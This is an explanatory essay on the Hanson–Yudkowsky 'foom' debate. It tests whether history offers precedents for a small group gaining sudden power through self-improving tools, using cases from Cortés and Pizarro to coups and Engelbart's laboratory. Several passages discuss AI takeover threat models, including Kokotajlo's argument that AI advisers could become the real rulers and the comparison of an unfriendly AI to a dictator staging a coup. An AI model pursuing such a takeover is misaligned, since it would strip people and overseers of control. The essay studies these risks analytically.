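# Has a small group ever gained sudden power by improving its own tools, and what does the answer say about an intelligence explosion?

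## The claim that it has never happened

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an artificial intelligence improves its own design, uses the improved design to find further improvements, and so comes to far exceed human ability. Some people who expect one also expect it to be local, meaning that a single project would carry out this process internally and become more powerful than everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson questioned this on historical grounds in *Friendly Teams* (November 2008). He wrote that small teams have at times suddenly gained disproportionate power, but that he could not recall a case in which they did so through tools that rapidly improved one another. He asked why we should then expect it of a small team of AI minds, or of a single one.

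The post came early in a long exchange on Hanson's blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later published it in full as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The debaters used "foom" to mean a sudden local takeover, in which one small group or one AI system improves itself and goes from negligible to dominant power quickly relative to the world around it. Hanson, a well-read economist, worded his claim modestly. He wrote "I can't recall a time", which is a statement about his own memory, and he offered one worked case but no survey.

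The idea he doubted dates to at least the mid-1960s, before either man took an interest in it. The statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. His argument doesn't settle whether a small group would control these machines, or how fast the machines would pull ahead of people. AI companies now discuss this cycle of machines designing better machines as a near prospect. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who expects that each version of its model Claude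 could build the next with no human involvement.

### UberTool

Hanson came to his question through two earlier posts. *Fund UberTool?*, of 12 November 2008, starts from the fact that toolmakers use tools. Hanson says one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when they improve the second. Some of these relations form a loop, such as when A aids B, B aids C, C aids D, and D aids A, which he calls a tool aid cycle. Lathes and screws form a cycle with two members, because a lathe can cut more accurate screws, which then go into a more accurate lathe.

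Hanson claims that tools improve together fastest when the cycles are short and the aiding relations are strong. Suppose, for illustration, that half of each improvement carries over to the next tool in the loop. A cycle of three links then returns an eighth of the original gain to its starting point, while a cycle of ten links returns less than a thousandth. A short cycle also tends to have a lower generation time, which is the time one full turn of the loop takes.

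Hanson calls a burst of this kind a storm of mutual improvement. He writes that storms usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had an effect large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. He does not name the three in that post, but elsewhere in the debate he lists the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Animal brains came long before human history, so he presumably meant the other three. Each began what he calls a growth mode, a long period in which the economy or population doubles at a roughly steady rate. The standard is strict enough that his *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022) leaves out language, writing and electronic computing, because none of them seemed to change the growth rate at the time.

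Hanson then imagines a venture capitalist reading a business plan from a firm named UberTool. The firm has chosen a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to spend millions pushing them through a storm of rapid improvement. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and work on tools that make its own tool developers more productive. It will keep working this way until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. The potential gains are so large that even a tiny probability of success might justify the investment. Hanson asks what it would take to convince the investor of even that tiny probability.

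Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the firm would need an innovation on the order of the human brain or industry, and that farming was too low a standard. If a project looked larger than farming, he saw no reason why its impact should be smaller than farming's.

UberTool's plan depends on two quantities. The first is the in-house share, the fraction of the progress a group uses that the group produces itself. The other is leakage, the spread of one group's advances to others by sale, copying, publication, theft or movement of staff. UberTool needs a very high in-house share and very low leakage, and Hanson thinks real tools do not allow the first. He wrote a post on the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team he considered the nearest thing to a real UberTool, though it displaced almost nobody. He then gave his explanation in *Friendly Teams*, which says that most tools need thousands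 of small insights besides the few key ones, and that the small insights usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. A firm that seals itself off loses its main source of those insights. This causal claim is arguably more interesting than the historical one, because it gives a reason why the record should be empty.

### Four tests for a precedent

A historical case counts against Hanson's claim only if it meets four conditions, none of them precise. The group must be small, its rise sudden and its power disproportionate, and the cause must be the group's own tools improving one another. Hanson himself grants that some cases meet the first three.

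A group counts as small if its people and resources are a tiny part of the world's when it starts. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a later passage in which Hanson used nearly those terms for AI, describing one AI system and a small supporting team with resources "tiny on a global scale". It is hard to decide who belongs to the group. In *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson*, an online discussion of these posts, one reader offered the two atomic bombs of August 1945 as a demonstration of an UberTool, and another answered that the United States was not a small team. The same thread includes the example of a coup, in which one general takes a whole country, and the reply that the general needs at least the implicit cooperation of an army. The group is always small if only the leader counts, but almost never if everyone whose help was necessary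 does. A fair count probably includes the people who direct the effort and share in its gains, though that still leaves room for argument.

Yudkowsky stretched the word differently. In a comment on *Friendly Teams*, he asked how Engelbart differed from the two successful world takeovers, and added that he did not mean farming or industry. His other contributions suggest that he meant the first self-copying molecules and the human brain. Both cases had a first mover, the group or lineage that first adopts a new growth mode or technology, but neither first mover was a team with a plan.

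Hanson put no number on suddenness in 2008, but according to the text in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, he later called it quite unlikely that an AI team could go from tiny to taking over the world "within a few weeks". Weeks are a poor standard for history. Armies and letters moved slowly for most of it, so a historian who insists on weeks will reject nearly every case, and an empty list would mean very little. A relative standard works better. A rise is sudden if it is over before the rest of the world can copy the group or organise against it, which might have meant decades in one century and months in another.

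Whether there is a precedent depends partly on how much power counts as disproportionate. UberTool aims at most of the world's industries, while Hanson's sentence about small teams requires only more power than their size would suggest. A firm that corners one market or a band that seizes one kingdom meets that lower threshold. It seems best to consider both thresholds and say which one each case meets. We are more likely to find a precedent at the lower threshold, but it will be weaker evidence about taking over a world.

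The causal test is the strictest. To pass, a group must have used its improved tools to improve its tools again, more than once, and its power must have come from that loop rather than from plunder, luck or a single invention. The bombs of 1945 fail here too, whatever one decides about the size of the team, because a bomb cannot help design better tools. It is still unclear what counts as a tool. A reader in the same discussion noticed that a firm can raise its efficiency with better chairs or with a better recruitment process, and that he had been treating the two as one kind of thing. If methods of organising people count as tools, then so do drill, bookkeeping and law, and many more groups are candidates. It is also unclear how much of its toolset a group must have made itself. Every real team has bought or borrowed most of what it works with, so the test can only be whether the group's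 own loop made the difference between it and its rivals.

### A takeover is not a speed-up

Hanson doubts that one small group would own the result of the next great transition, but he expects the change to be fast. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *The Weak Inside View*, Hanson expects that the economy would double every week to month after the transition. A general speed-up, in which a whole economy or field grows faster and no single group pulls far ahead, can be very fast without involving a takeover.

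Yudkowsky also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general economic or technological speed-up. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argues that models of faster growth need not include any agent smarter than a human, let alone one that invents still smarter agents. Current definitions also differ in whether they refer to the whole economy or a single project. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, whereas foom means that a single project's capabilities rapidly outpace the rest of the world.

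A simple equation helps separate how fast capability grows from who holds it. Suppose capability A grows at the rate dA/dt = kA^r, where k is a constant and r is the returns exponent. If r equals 1, capability doubles at regular intervals. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last (at r = 2, half the time). If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer. A could be the capability of one laboratory or of the whole world, so an argument for a takeover has to show that one group would hold the capability, as well as that r exceeds 1.

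### From an empty record to a forecast

Psychologists have studied the kind of inference Hanson makes from past to future, and a story Daniel Kahneman tells in *Beware the ‘inside view’* shows how it works. In the 1970s Kahneman led a team writing a high-school course on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked the members to write down how long the rest would take, and their answers clustered around two years. He then asked one of them, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Kahneman's team took another eight years to finish.

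The members had taken the inside view, which means reasoning from the causes at work in the case at hand. Here those were the outline, the chapters already written, and the pace so far. Fox's answer gave them the outside view, a forecast from the record of similar cases. The teams he had in mind were the reference class, the set of past cases chosen as similar enough to be informative. The 40 percent was a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs within such a class. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the eight-year figure a fluke, and his general case for the method assumes a properly chosen reference class.

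Hanson never numbered the steps of his own argument, but it comes to this:

1. No small group has ever gained sudden, disproportionate power by means of its own mutually improving tools.
2. Many groups have had the chance to do so.
3. A self-improving AI project is like those groups in the respects that matter.
4. A sudden takeover by such a project is therefore unlikely.

The first premise is a historical claim that one clear counterexample would refute. The premise about how many chances there were deserves more attention than it gets. Fox could say roughly how many teams had tried and how many of them had failed, whereas Hanson counts zero successes without saying how many groups tried. If only a handful did, their failure is weak evidence. Yudkowsky objects most to the premise that AI projects resemble earlier toolmakers, because he thinks the outside view is unreliable when the underlying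 causes change.

People still make arguments of this form. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues from the outside view that large discontinuous jumps are rare in fields where people have been working hard to improve a measure, but concedes that a big enough paradigm change could put AI outside this class of fields. Its base rate is for jumps in technical progress, so it cannot replace the one Hanson needs, which is for groups gaining power.

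### The estimates of 2008

On 18 November 2008, in *Setting the Stage*, Hanson estimated the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning" go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it at less than 1 percent and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%". The second figure is Hanson's interpretation of Yudkowsky's view. In the reply printed in the book, Yudkowsky credited Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion but did not comment on the figure. Hanson set no deadline for the event. He used "hand-coded" to distinguish AI that programmers write directly from software copies of human brains, which he thought would come first. Today's leading systems, which learn from data, fit neither description well.

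They agreed that machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working on how to make it "friendly". They also agreed that mathematics and deep insight can be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogy. Hanson's list of shared views includes the statement that long-term historical trends are suggestive of future events, "but not strongly so". This is a real concession, since he was arguing from history, and it makes his figure of under 1 percent look rather bold if the absence of precedents is all that supports it.

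Hanson also argued that he was relying on abstractions from people who study economic growth, which others had tried out on many dissimilar events, while Yudkowsky was relying on his own abstractions, which few analysts had adopted. He concluded that it was up to Yudkowsky to show why a single, suddenly superpowerful AI was more likely than it might otherwise seem.

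## Small groups that gained great power suddenly

The Spanish and Portuguese conquerors of the early sixteenth century are the obvious candidates for a counterexample to Hanson's first premise. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world with only a modest advantage, and that an AI takeover is therefore less implausible than people sometimes think. Kokotajlo forecasts AI progress and wrote the essay for the research project AI Impacts. He warned readers that he was not a historian.

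### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. The emperor let Cortés into the city. Cortés took him hostage and governed through him until a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to the coast to arrest Cortés for leading an illegal expedition. Cortés hurried back, defeated it and took the survivors into his army, but the Aztecs then rebelled and drove him out of the city in the summer of 1520. He returned the next year and took Tenochtitlan after a three-month siege, little more than two years after his landing.

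Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men. He entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 167 men and no native allies, surprised an imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000, and captured the emperor Atahualpa, according to the economic historian Philip Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). He extorted 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold before executing him in 1533. When the Incas rebelled in 1536, 190 Spaniards in Cuzco, with some native help, held out for a year against an army of over 100,000. Pizarro took control of the top of the Inca state in months, but the Spanish did not control the whole region until about 1572.

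By contrast, Afonso de Albuquerque wanted Portugal to take the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. At Malacca in 1511 the defenders outnumbered the Portuguese nearly twenty to one, and Albuquerque's men turned back their war elephants with pikes. Kokotajlo dates the plan to 1506 and its completion to 1513. The completion date is generous, since Albuquerque's assault on Aden failed that year and he did not secure Hormuz until 1515. Even so, nine years is very fast for a small kingdom on the far side of Africa.

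The first reader to reply to the essay asked about disease. Europeans brought smallpox and other infections to people with no immunity, and this is popularly thought to explain most of their conquests. Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had already held the city and lost it. Hoffman largely agrees. He dates the epidemic in Tenochtitlan to the end of 1520 and says enough Aztec warriors survived it to force a bitter siege. The epidemic also killed Cortés's native allies, but it helped him in two ways. It killed the Aztec ruler, which left an inexperienced successor in charge a few months before the siege, and it allowed Cortés to replace his allies' dead leaders with men loyal to him. In Peru, an epidemic killed the previous Inca ruler and helped to start a civil war that ended just as Pizarro arrived, though historians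 doubt that the disease was smallpox.

So disease probably mattered most by causing political disorder. For anyone who gives disease more weight than he does, Kokotajlo offered the weaker conclusion that a moderate advantage in technology and experience, combined with general chaos, can let a tiny group dominate a much larger region. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had been reading history books on the subject and had not changed his overall opinion.

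Local allies are a bigger objection to calling these groups small. By Hoffman's figures, Cortés had 904 Europeans and some 75,000 native allies at the final siege of Tenochtitlan, or about 83 allies to each European. Some historians, including Jeremy Black and Henry Kamen, conclude that Cortés won because other peoples hated the Aztecs, and that his weapons made little difference. Hoffman replies that the allies joined Cortés because of his weapons. They could not beat the Aztec army by themselves, but the Spaniards could open a breach in its lines for them to exploit.

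This is a good argument that weapons were important, but it also means that neither side of the alliance could have won alone. If we count only those who directed the effort and shared in its gains, the group mostly excludes the allies, because the Spanish later broke their treaties with them and took control of the whole region. It seems fair to call Cortés's group small by that definition, although it could not have succeeded unless tens of thousands of other people had misjudged it.

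Kokotajlo doubts that technology is the whole explanation. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it expertly, and leaving. He doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better. He thinks they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic skill that the conquerors had gained from experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for more than a century. Hoffman similarly notes that over half of Pizarro's men had probably fought Native Americans before. The two writers differ less than they appear to, because Hoffman counts tactics, training and administration as part of what he calls the gunpowder technology.

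Kokotajlo's three cases are all successes, so they don't show how many such expeditions failed. He denies that he picked them to suit his conclusion, and argues that three conquerors from one small region within a few decades can hardly be a coincidence. He had not heard of Albuquerque when he began the essay, but he went looking for a third success because the first two led him to expect one. Hoffman mentions some failures, including the Spanish and Portuguese attempt to conquer the kingdom of Ndongo in Angola. The nomadic Plains Indians of North America adopted parts of the European technology and fought on into the nineteenth century. The method seems to have worked best against centralised empires, where a small force could capture the ruler and give orders through him.

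None of these men gained power by repeatedly using his tools to make better ones. Cortés comes closest, because he built some of his own equipment. During his first stay in Tenochtitlan he had four brigantines made, small armed galleys that could control the lake. After the Aztecs destroyed them, he had thirteen more built at a safe distance, some fifty miles away, and porters carried them to the lake in pieces. These ships cut off the city's food and shelled its buildings. But Cortés didn't use the brigantines to build better ones, and he had brought the skills for making them from Europe, along with his steel, horses and guns.

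### A loop the size of a continent

Europeans had improved these weapons for generations, and a real feedback loop may have driven that improvement. Hoffman has spent much of his career studying why Europe in particular had it. Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016) quotes his remark that gunpowder "allows a small number of people to exercise a lot of influence". Gunpowder came from China, and so did the first known volley fire, in which rows of soldiers take turns to shoot and reload. The Ottomans made good artillery in the early sixteenth century. But by the late seventeenth century, if not earlier, both China and the Ottomans had fallen behind western Europe.

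Hoffman finds the usual explanation, competition among Europe's many states, insufficient. India in the eighteenth century also had constant wars and competitive markets, and its armies adopted new weapons quickly, yet most of the innovations still came from Europe. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012) and the later book, he explains the difference with a model of a tournament, a contest that can drive contestants to enormous effort to win a prize.

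Two rulers decide whether to fight over a prize worth P, which might be territory, glory or a trade monopoly. The loser gets nothing. Each must first pay a fixed cost b to set up an army and a tax system, and then decides how much to spend on winning. Let z₁ and z₂ be the resources they commit, and c₁ and c₂ the political cost to each of raising one unit. A common formula for such contests gives the first ruler a chance of winning equal to z₁/(z₁ + z₂), so that his expected gain is

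P · z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b.

If each ruler makes the best choice given what the other does, together they commit P/(c₁ + c₂) units of resources. They therefore spend more when the prize P is more valuable and the political costs c₁ and c₂ are lower. If the second ruler has the higher cost, he will fight only if P is at least b(1 + c₂/c₁)², where b is the fixed cost. With equal political costs, the prize has to be worth four times the fixed cost. If the second ruler finds it three times as hard to raise resources as the first, it has to be worth sixteen times the fixed cost, so he will usually not fight. The most intense contests are therefore between well-matched rivals.

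Hoffman then adds learning by doing. Armies that fight more, and spend more on fighting, find more flaws in their weapons and tactics, and they fix some of them before the next war. The gains are largest when the technology is new and has a lot of room for improvement, as gunpowder weapons did.

Early modern Europe fits the model well. Its principal powers were at war on average 71 percent of the time between 1550 and 1600, and 54 percent of the time between 1650 and 1700. Between 40 and 80 percent of government budgets went directly to the military. The rulers who chose to fight risked little themselves, while their subjects paid the taxes and died in the wars. Hoffman finds no major western European monarch who lost his throne after defeat in a foreign war between 1498 and 1789.

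Hoffman also tried to measure how fast the weapons improved. *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (Hoffman, 2011) compares the prices of guns with the cost of the labour and materials used to make them. If a cannon gets cheaper relative to its inputs, its makers have become more productive. On this measure, productivity grew by 0.6 percent a year for French artillery between 1463 and 1785, and by 1.4 percent for English artillery between 1382 and 1439. For French muskets the rate was only 0.1 percent. A second method, which compares the prices of weapons with those of ordinary goods such as spades and nails, gives between 0.3 and 2.4 percent. In large sectors of a pre-industrial economy, productivity growth rarely exceeded 0.1 percent a year for long. The price data are patchy, but Hoffman thinks they understate the true rate, because they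 leave out naval warfare and most improvements in quality.

Better weapons raised the French infantry's average rate of fire about tenfold between 1600 and 1750, or about 1.5 percent a year. Around 1600 the average infantryman, counting the pikemen who had no gun, fired about one successful shot every five minutes. By 1750, with flintlocks, paper cartridges and bayonets in place of pikes, he fired two a minute. Progress was faster in the last fifty years than in the century before, which might suggest that a feedback loop was speeding up, but the evidence is weak because it consists of three data points that rely on assumed misfire rates.

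These rates are remarkable for their time but extremely slow by the standard of a sudden takeover. At 1.5 percent a year, performance doubles every 46 years. No single group owned the improvement either, because gunmakers moved between cities and countries, and every army could learn from its enemies. Cortés's in-house share was close to zero. Like many others, he could buy the results of a long arms race, and he took them to a place where nobody else had them.

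Europe kept its lead even though its technology spread. Europeans exported guns to the rest of the world from the sixteenth century onwards, and European experts worked for rulers across Asia. In seventeenth-century China, even Jesuit missionaries helped the emperor make better cannons. The buyers got good weapons, but not the wars and budgets that kept producing better ones. A lead can apparently survive the spread of a product if the process that improves the product doesn't spread with it. This supports the general case for a lasting lead, though the leader here was a continent rather than a small group.

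### The East India Company

The English East India Company was a firm, so it resembles UberTool more closely than any conquistador does. London merchants founded it in 1600, and for a century and a half it was mainly a trading business. In June 1757 one of its officers, Robert Clive, led about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, and defeated the ruler of Bengal's army of perhaps 50,000 at Plassey. Clive had secured much of the result in advance through a deal with Mir Jafar, a commander on the other side, who held his troops back and became ruler of Bengal in return. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, one of the richest provinces in Asia. By 1818 the Company was the dominant power in India.

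Better weapons explain only part of this. European drill and field artillery gave the Company an advantage in the 1750s, but its Indian rivals copied both, and in 1780 the state of Mysore destroyed a Company force at Pollilur. Finance and organisation probably mattered more. The Company could borrow from Indian bankers, and it paid its soldiers more reliably than most rivals did. It could also survive the death of any leader, whereas a kingdom could break up over a succession.

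Above all, the Company had a feedback loop in which taxes from Bengal paid for soldiers, who conquered territory that yielded more taxes. By the early nineteenth century its army had around 200,000 men, nearly all of them Indian. The loop belonged to a single organisation, as Hanson's question requires, but it ran on revenue, and the Company did not use its muskets to design better ones. If one stretched the word "tool" to cover tax collection and military administration, the Company would partly pass the causal test.

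The East India Company's rise would still be too slow to count as sudden. It took 61 years, from Plassey to 1818, which gave rivals time to copy the Company's methods and organise against it. They did both and lost anyway, so the case is better evidence for a slow takeover than for a sudden one. Despite its conquests, the Company remained subject to the British government. Its near-bankruptcy in 1772 gave Parliament an opening to regulate it, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858.

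### Coups

Military coups are much more common than conquests by adventurers, and much quicker. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, checked 14 earlier lists against news reports and found 457 attempts in 94 countries. Of these, 227 (49.7 percent) succeeded, nearly four a year. The dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* gives 245 successes up to 2024, using a later version of the same data. Powell and Thyne have since added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions.

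A success rate of one half overstates the chances of someone who starts planning a coup, because Powell and Thyne count only attempts in which somebody visibly moved to take power. They leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent them. If the police arrest a group of officers the night before, that failure isn't counted. The standard for success is also low, since the plotters only have to hold power for seven days. The men who removed Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 did not meet it, because they held power for only three.

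Coups easily pass the tests of size and speed if only the plotters count as the group. They also give a few people control of a whole country, which meets the lower threshold for disproportionate power, though it falls far short of dominating most of the world's industries. But this power does not come from better tools. The plotters use an organisation that already obeys orders, and their success depends on whether it obeys theirs. Senegal's prime minister Mamadou Dia failed in his 1962 coup attempt because he could not win enough support in the army.

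Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup requires the perpetrators to come from the military or another part of the state, so their data can't show that only insiders can seize a state. The definition excludes attempts by foreign governments and mercenaries. Some earlier lists included outsiders, but Powell and Thyne discarded only 18 events for that reason, which weakly suggests that outsiders seldom try.

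In *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson*, the reader who raised coups argued that an unfriendly AI would resemble a dictator much more than a firm. If he is right, Hanson chose the wrong reference class, and the right one contains hundreds of successes. But a general starts with soldiers who are used to obeying him, and an AI system would need something comparable before it could seize power in the same way.

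### The atomic bomb

Another reader in that discussion proposed the atomic bomb as an UberTool. The clearest problem with this example is that the group that built it was large. The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion at the time. Only a few thousand of them worked at Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs. The rest of the workforce also has to be counted, because most of the money and labour went into the plants that produced the uranium and plutonium, and the designs would have been useless without them. Few other countries could have afforded the attempt during the war.

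The atomic bomb gave the United States sole possession of a weapon that seemed decisive, from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. In those four years the United States did not come to dominate the world, at least not to the point where it could impose its will on the Soviet Union.

Part of the reason is that the United States had very few bombs. By the usual count it had about nine in the middle of 1946, thirteen a year later, and around fifty in the middle of 1948. Crews had to assemble each bomb before use, and only a few aircraft could carry them. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities and concluded that it would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

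The American stockpile grew quickly, to roughly 300 bombs by 1950. If the monopoly had lasted ten years, the balance of power might have been very different. It lasted four years because secrets leaked and because the Soviet Union made an enormous effort of its own. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet bomb followed it closely. The American government also published a general account of the project within days of Hiroshima. The bombing itself had already shown everyone that a bomb was possible, which had been one of the most valuable secrets.

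American leaders never seriously tried to turn their nuclear monopoly into world rule. In 1946 they proposed placing atomic energy under international control, on terms that the Soviet Union rejected. We therefore don't know what a more ruthless government could have achieved with fifty bombs, which weakens this case as evidence that dominance was impossible.

### Partial precedents

None of these cases passes all four tests, so Hanson's first premise survives, though several are partial precedents. The small groups that rose suddenly, the conquistadors and the coup plotters, used weapons or armies that other people had built. The conquistadors' weapons came from a loop of improvement that ran across a whole continent and took centuries. No small group seems to have gained power suddenly through such a loop of its own.

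But this is not enough to support Hanson's conclusion, because a small group can evidently take over an empire or a state without any self-improvement loop. This is the main reason Kokotajlo's essay matters. He argues that an AI would not need godlike technology to take over, and suggests that people with AI advisers might defeat people without them and that the advisers could then become the real rulers. If he is right, a project that improved itself only moderately could still be dangerous.

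It is unclear how far that argument applies. The Aztecs and Incas had never met an enemy like the Spanish, and no outside power came to help them. EdoArad, a reader of the essay, asked why we do not see more such takeovers today, and suggested that the leading nations might punish anyone who tried. Every success above was also limited to one country, one region or one set of trade routes. Only western Europe as a whole came close to taking over the world. It controlled about 35 percent of the world's land by 1800, when industry had barely begun to spread, and 84 percent by 1914.

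| Case | Small group | Sudden | Disproportionate power | Own tools improving one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Mexico, 1519–1521 | Yes, if his allies do not count | Yes, about two years | Yes, over one empire | No |
| Pizarro in Peru, from 1532 | Yes | Yes at the top; full control took 40 years | Yes, over one empire | No |
| Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean, 1506–1515 | Yes, with royal support | Yes, nine years | Partly: ports and sea trade | No |
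| East India Company, 1757–1818 | Partly: few directors, a huge army | No, six decades | Yes, over most of India | Mostly no: the loop ran on taxes |
| Successful coups since 1950 | Yes, if only the plotters count | Yes, often within days | Yes, over one state | No |
| American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949 | No | Yes | Partly: no control over the Soviet Union | No |
| Western European states, 1500–1800 | No | No | Yes, over about a third of the world's land | Partly: they learned from constant war |

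## Groups that built tools to improve their own tools

Unlike the conquistadors, who gained power suddenly, Douglas Engelbart had a loop of self-improvement, but he gained no power. He was an American engineer who ran a computer laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California. He suits Hanson's comparison with UberTool well because he planned his loop in advance, described it in print, and spent more than a decade trying to make it work.

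### Engelbart's plan

Engelbart set out the plan in a 1962 report for the US Air Force. He wanted to use computers to make people better at solving complex problems, at a time when hardly anyone had used a computer interactively. He pictured a person's abilities as a hierarchy, in which simple skills such as writing down a word support larger ones such as drafting an argument. This led him to expect more than faster typing. As the writer Michael Nielsen (2015) explains in slides about the report, even a tiny change in the simple skills may spread up through the hierarchy and greatly change what a person can do at the top.

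In the report, Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers. He listed nine reasons, the last of which was that programmers could use the results on the research itself, which consisted largely of programming. He proposed a group of four to six people whose job would be to make themselves more effective at that job. They would begin with tools for writing and changing simple text and work up to programming as a whole. Later, one group would build tools for toolmakers while another turned those tools into systems for the outside world. The Doug Engelbart Institute quotes the report's precept that researchers should pursue the quickest gains first and use the added effectiveness to pursue the next ones.

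Engelbart had high hopes for the system. In a fictional scene in his report, a user named Joe says three people with the system are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without it. Joe also types 180 words a minute on a keyset, a small chorded keyboard on which the typist presses several keys at once. The programmer Kragen Javier Sitaker (2018), in *Commentaries on reading Engelbart's "Augmenting Human Intellect"*, mentions anecdotes that real users reached only about 50 words a minute. Stenographers regularly type well over 180 on a different chorded keyboard, but Engelbart kept to his own design into the 1980s.

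### The laboratory

Engelbart got money for his own laboratory in 1963, mostly from military agencies. He called his method bootstrapping, which *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) describes as building a tool, testing it during the inventive process, and then refining it. *Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques* (Engelbart, 1969), a report to NASA, describes a programming system called COPE that the group translated into COPE's own language. From then on, they used COPE's debugging features to debug and extend COPE. They also wrote and edited the report itself using the system it describes.

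There is much less evidence that the loop made them faster. In 1962 Engelbart predicted that if the group was making headway, this would be obvious within about a year, without careful measurements. By 1969 he thought the group would need hundreds of hours with the tools before it could gauge how much they changed the work. He offered his own testimony that, after eight hours at the screen, he wrote faster and more freely, liked the results better, and felt that the practice would speed up the growth of his intellectual ability. But the whole group had shared a single screen for the first part of the project, so most of them had had little chance to improve.

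On 9 December 1968, Engelbart demonstrated the group's main product, the oN-Line System (NLS), to more than 1,000 computer professionals in San Francisco. In ninety minutes they saw a mouse, linked documents, shared editing and live video, most of them for the first time. The Computer History Museum says the team had by then prototyped many of the core features of the next forty years of computing. The Doug Engelbart Institute, which is not a neutral source, credits this output largely to everyone on the team working with the new tools.

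The laboratory had about 30 people in 1969 and 50 at its peak, but it was soon in trouble. Robert Taylor, its patron at the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, left in 1969. That year Congress introduced the Mansfield Amendment, which, as Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* recounts, restricted the Pentagon's basic research to work directly related to a specific military function. Several of the engineers who had created NLS left in 1970 and 1971 for Xerox's new research centre, PARC, where Taylor also went, and people joked that Engelbart's laboratory was a training programme for PARC.

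Engelbart had meanwhile volunteered to run the information centre of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, because he hoped its users would adopt NLS. Many of them found NLS hard to learn and used simpler programs. In 1972 he set up compulsory discussion groups in the laboratory, where staff complained about unclear goals and his leadership. ARPA stopped its funding in 1974, and SRI sold the project in 1977.

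### Two explanations

Hanson blames the lack of a large community to supply the small insights. In *Friendly Teams* he doubts that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time to see a demonstration of modern tools. Bardini and Friedewald quote a 1973 memo that gives his view some support. In it Richard Watson, one of the laboratory's managers, admitted that the information centre had often seen its users' needs in terms of NLS and so failed to meet them. The keyset looks like a similar mistake, and a larger market would probably have corrected it. Sitaker estimates that office workers took 20 years to begin adopting Engelbart's innovations, and that society took 40 to adopt them broadly.

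Yudkowsky's explanation is that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough. They helped with the visible part of intellectual work, such as typing and rearranging text, but people do the hard part in their heads, and no computer of the time could help with that. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the labour of writing comes from using a typewriter, a gain he expected to be 20 percent would be only 2 percent. The error would matter most when the group used its tools to build better ones, because designing a better computer system depends far more on ideas than on typing.

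Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10 percent more productive than one in the 1950s, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that computers obviously help far more than that with some problems, such as difficult integrals, but that he was interested only in improvements people could reinvest in making the next tools. He noted that some programmers still strongly preferred Emacs, a text editor from the 1970s, and doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

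Sitaker compared his own work in 2018 with Engelbart's hopes. His laptop could multiply about 2.5 million times faster than Stretch, an IBM supercomputer of 1961. Yet he did most of his thinking as he would have in 1962, with typed notes, pencil and paper, though he could look things up and revise more easily. This is one man's impression, but it fits Yudkowsky's explanation.

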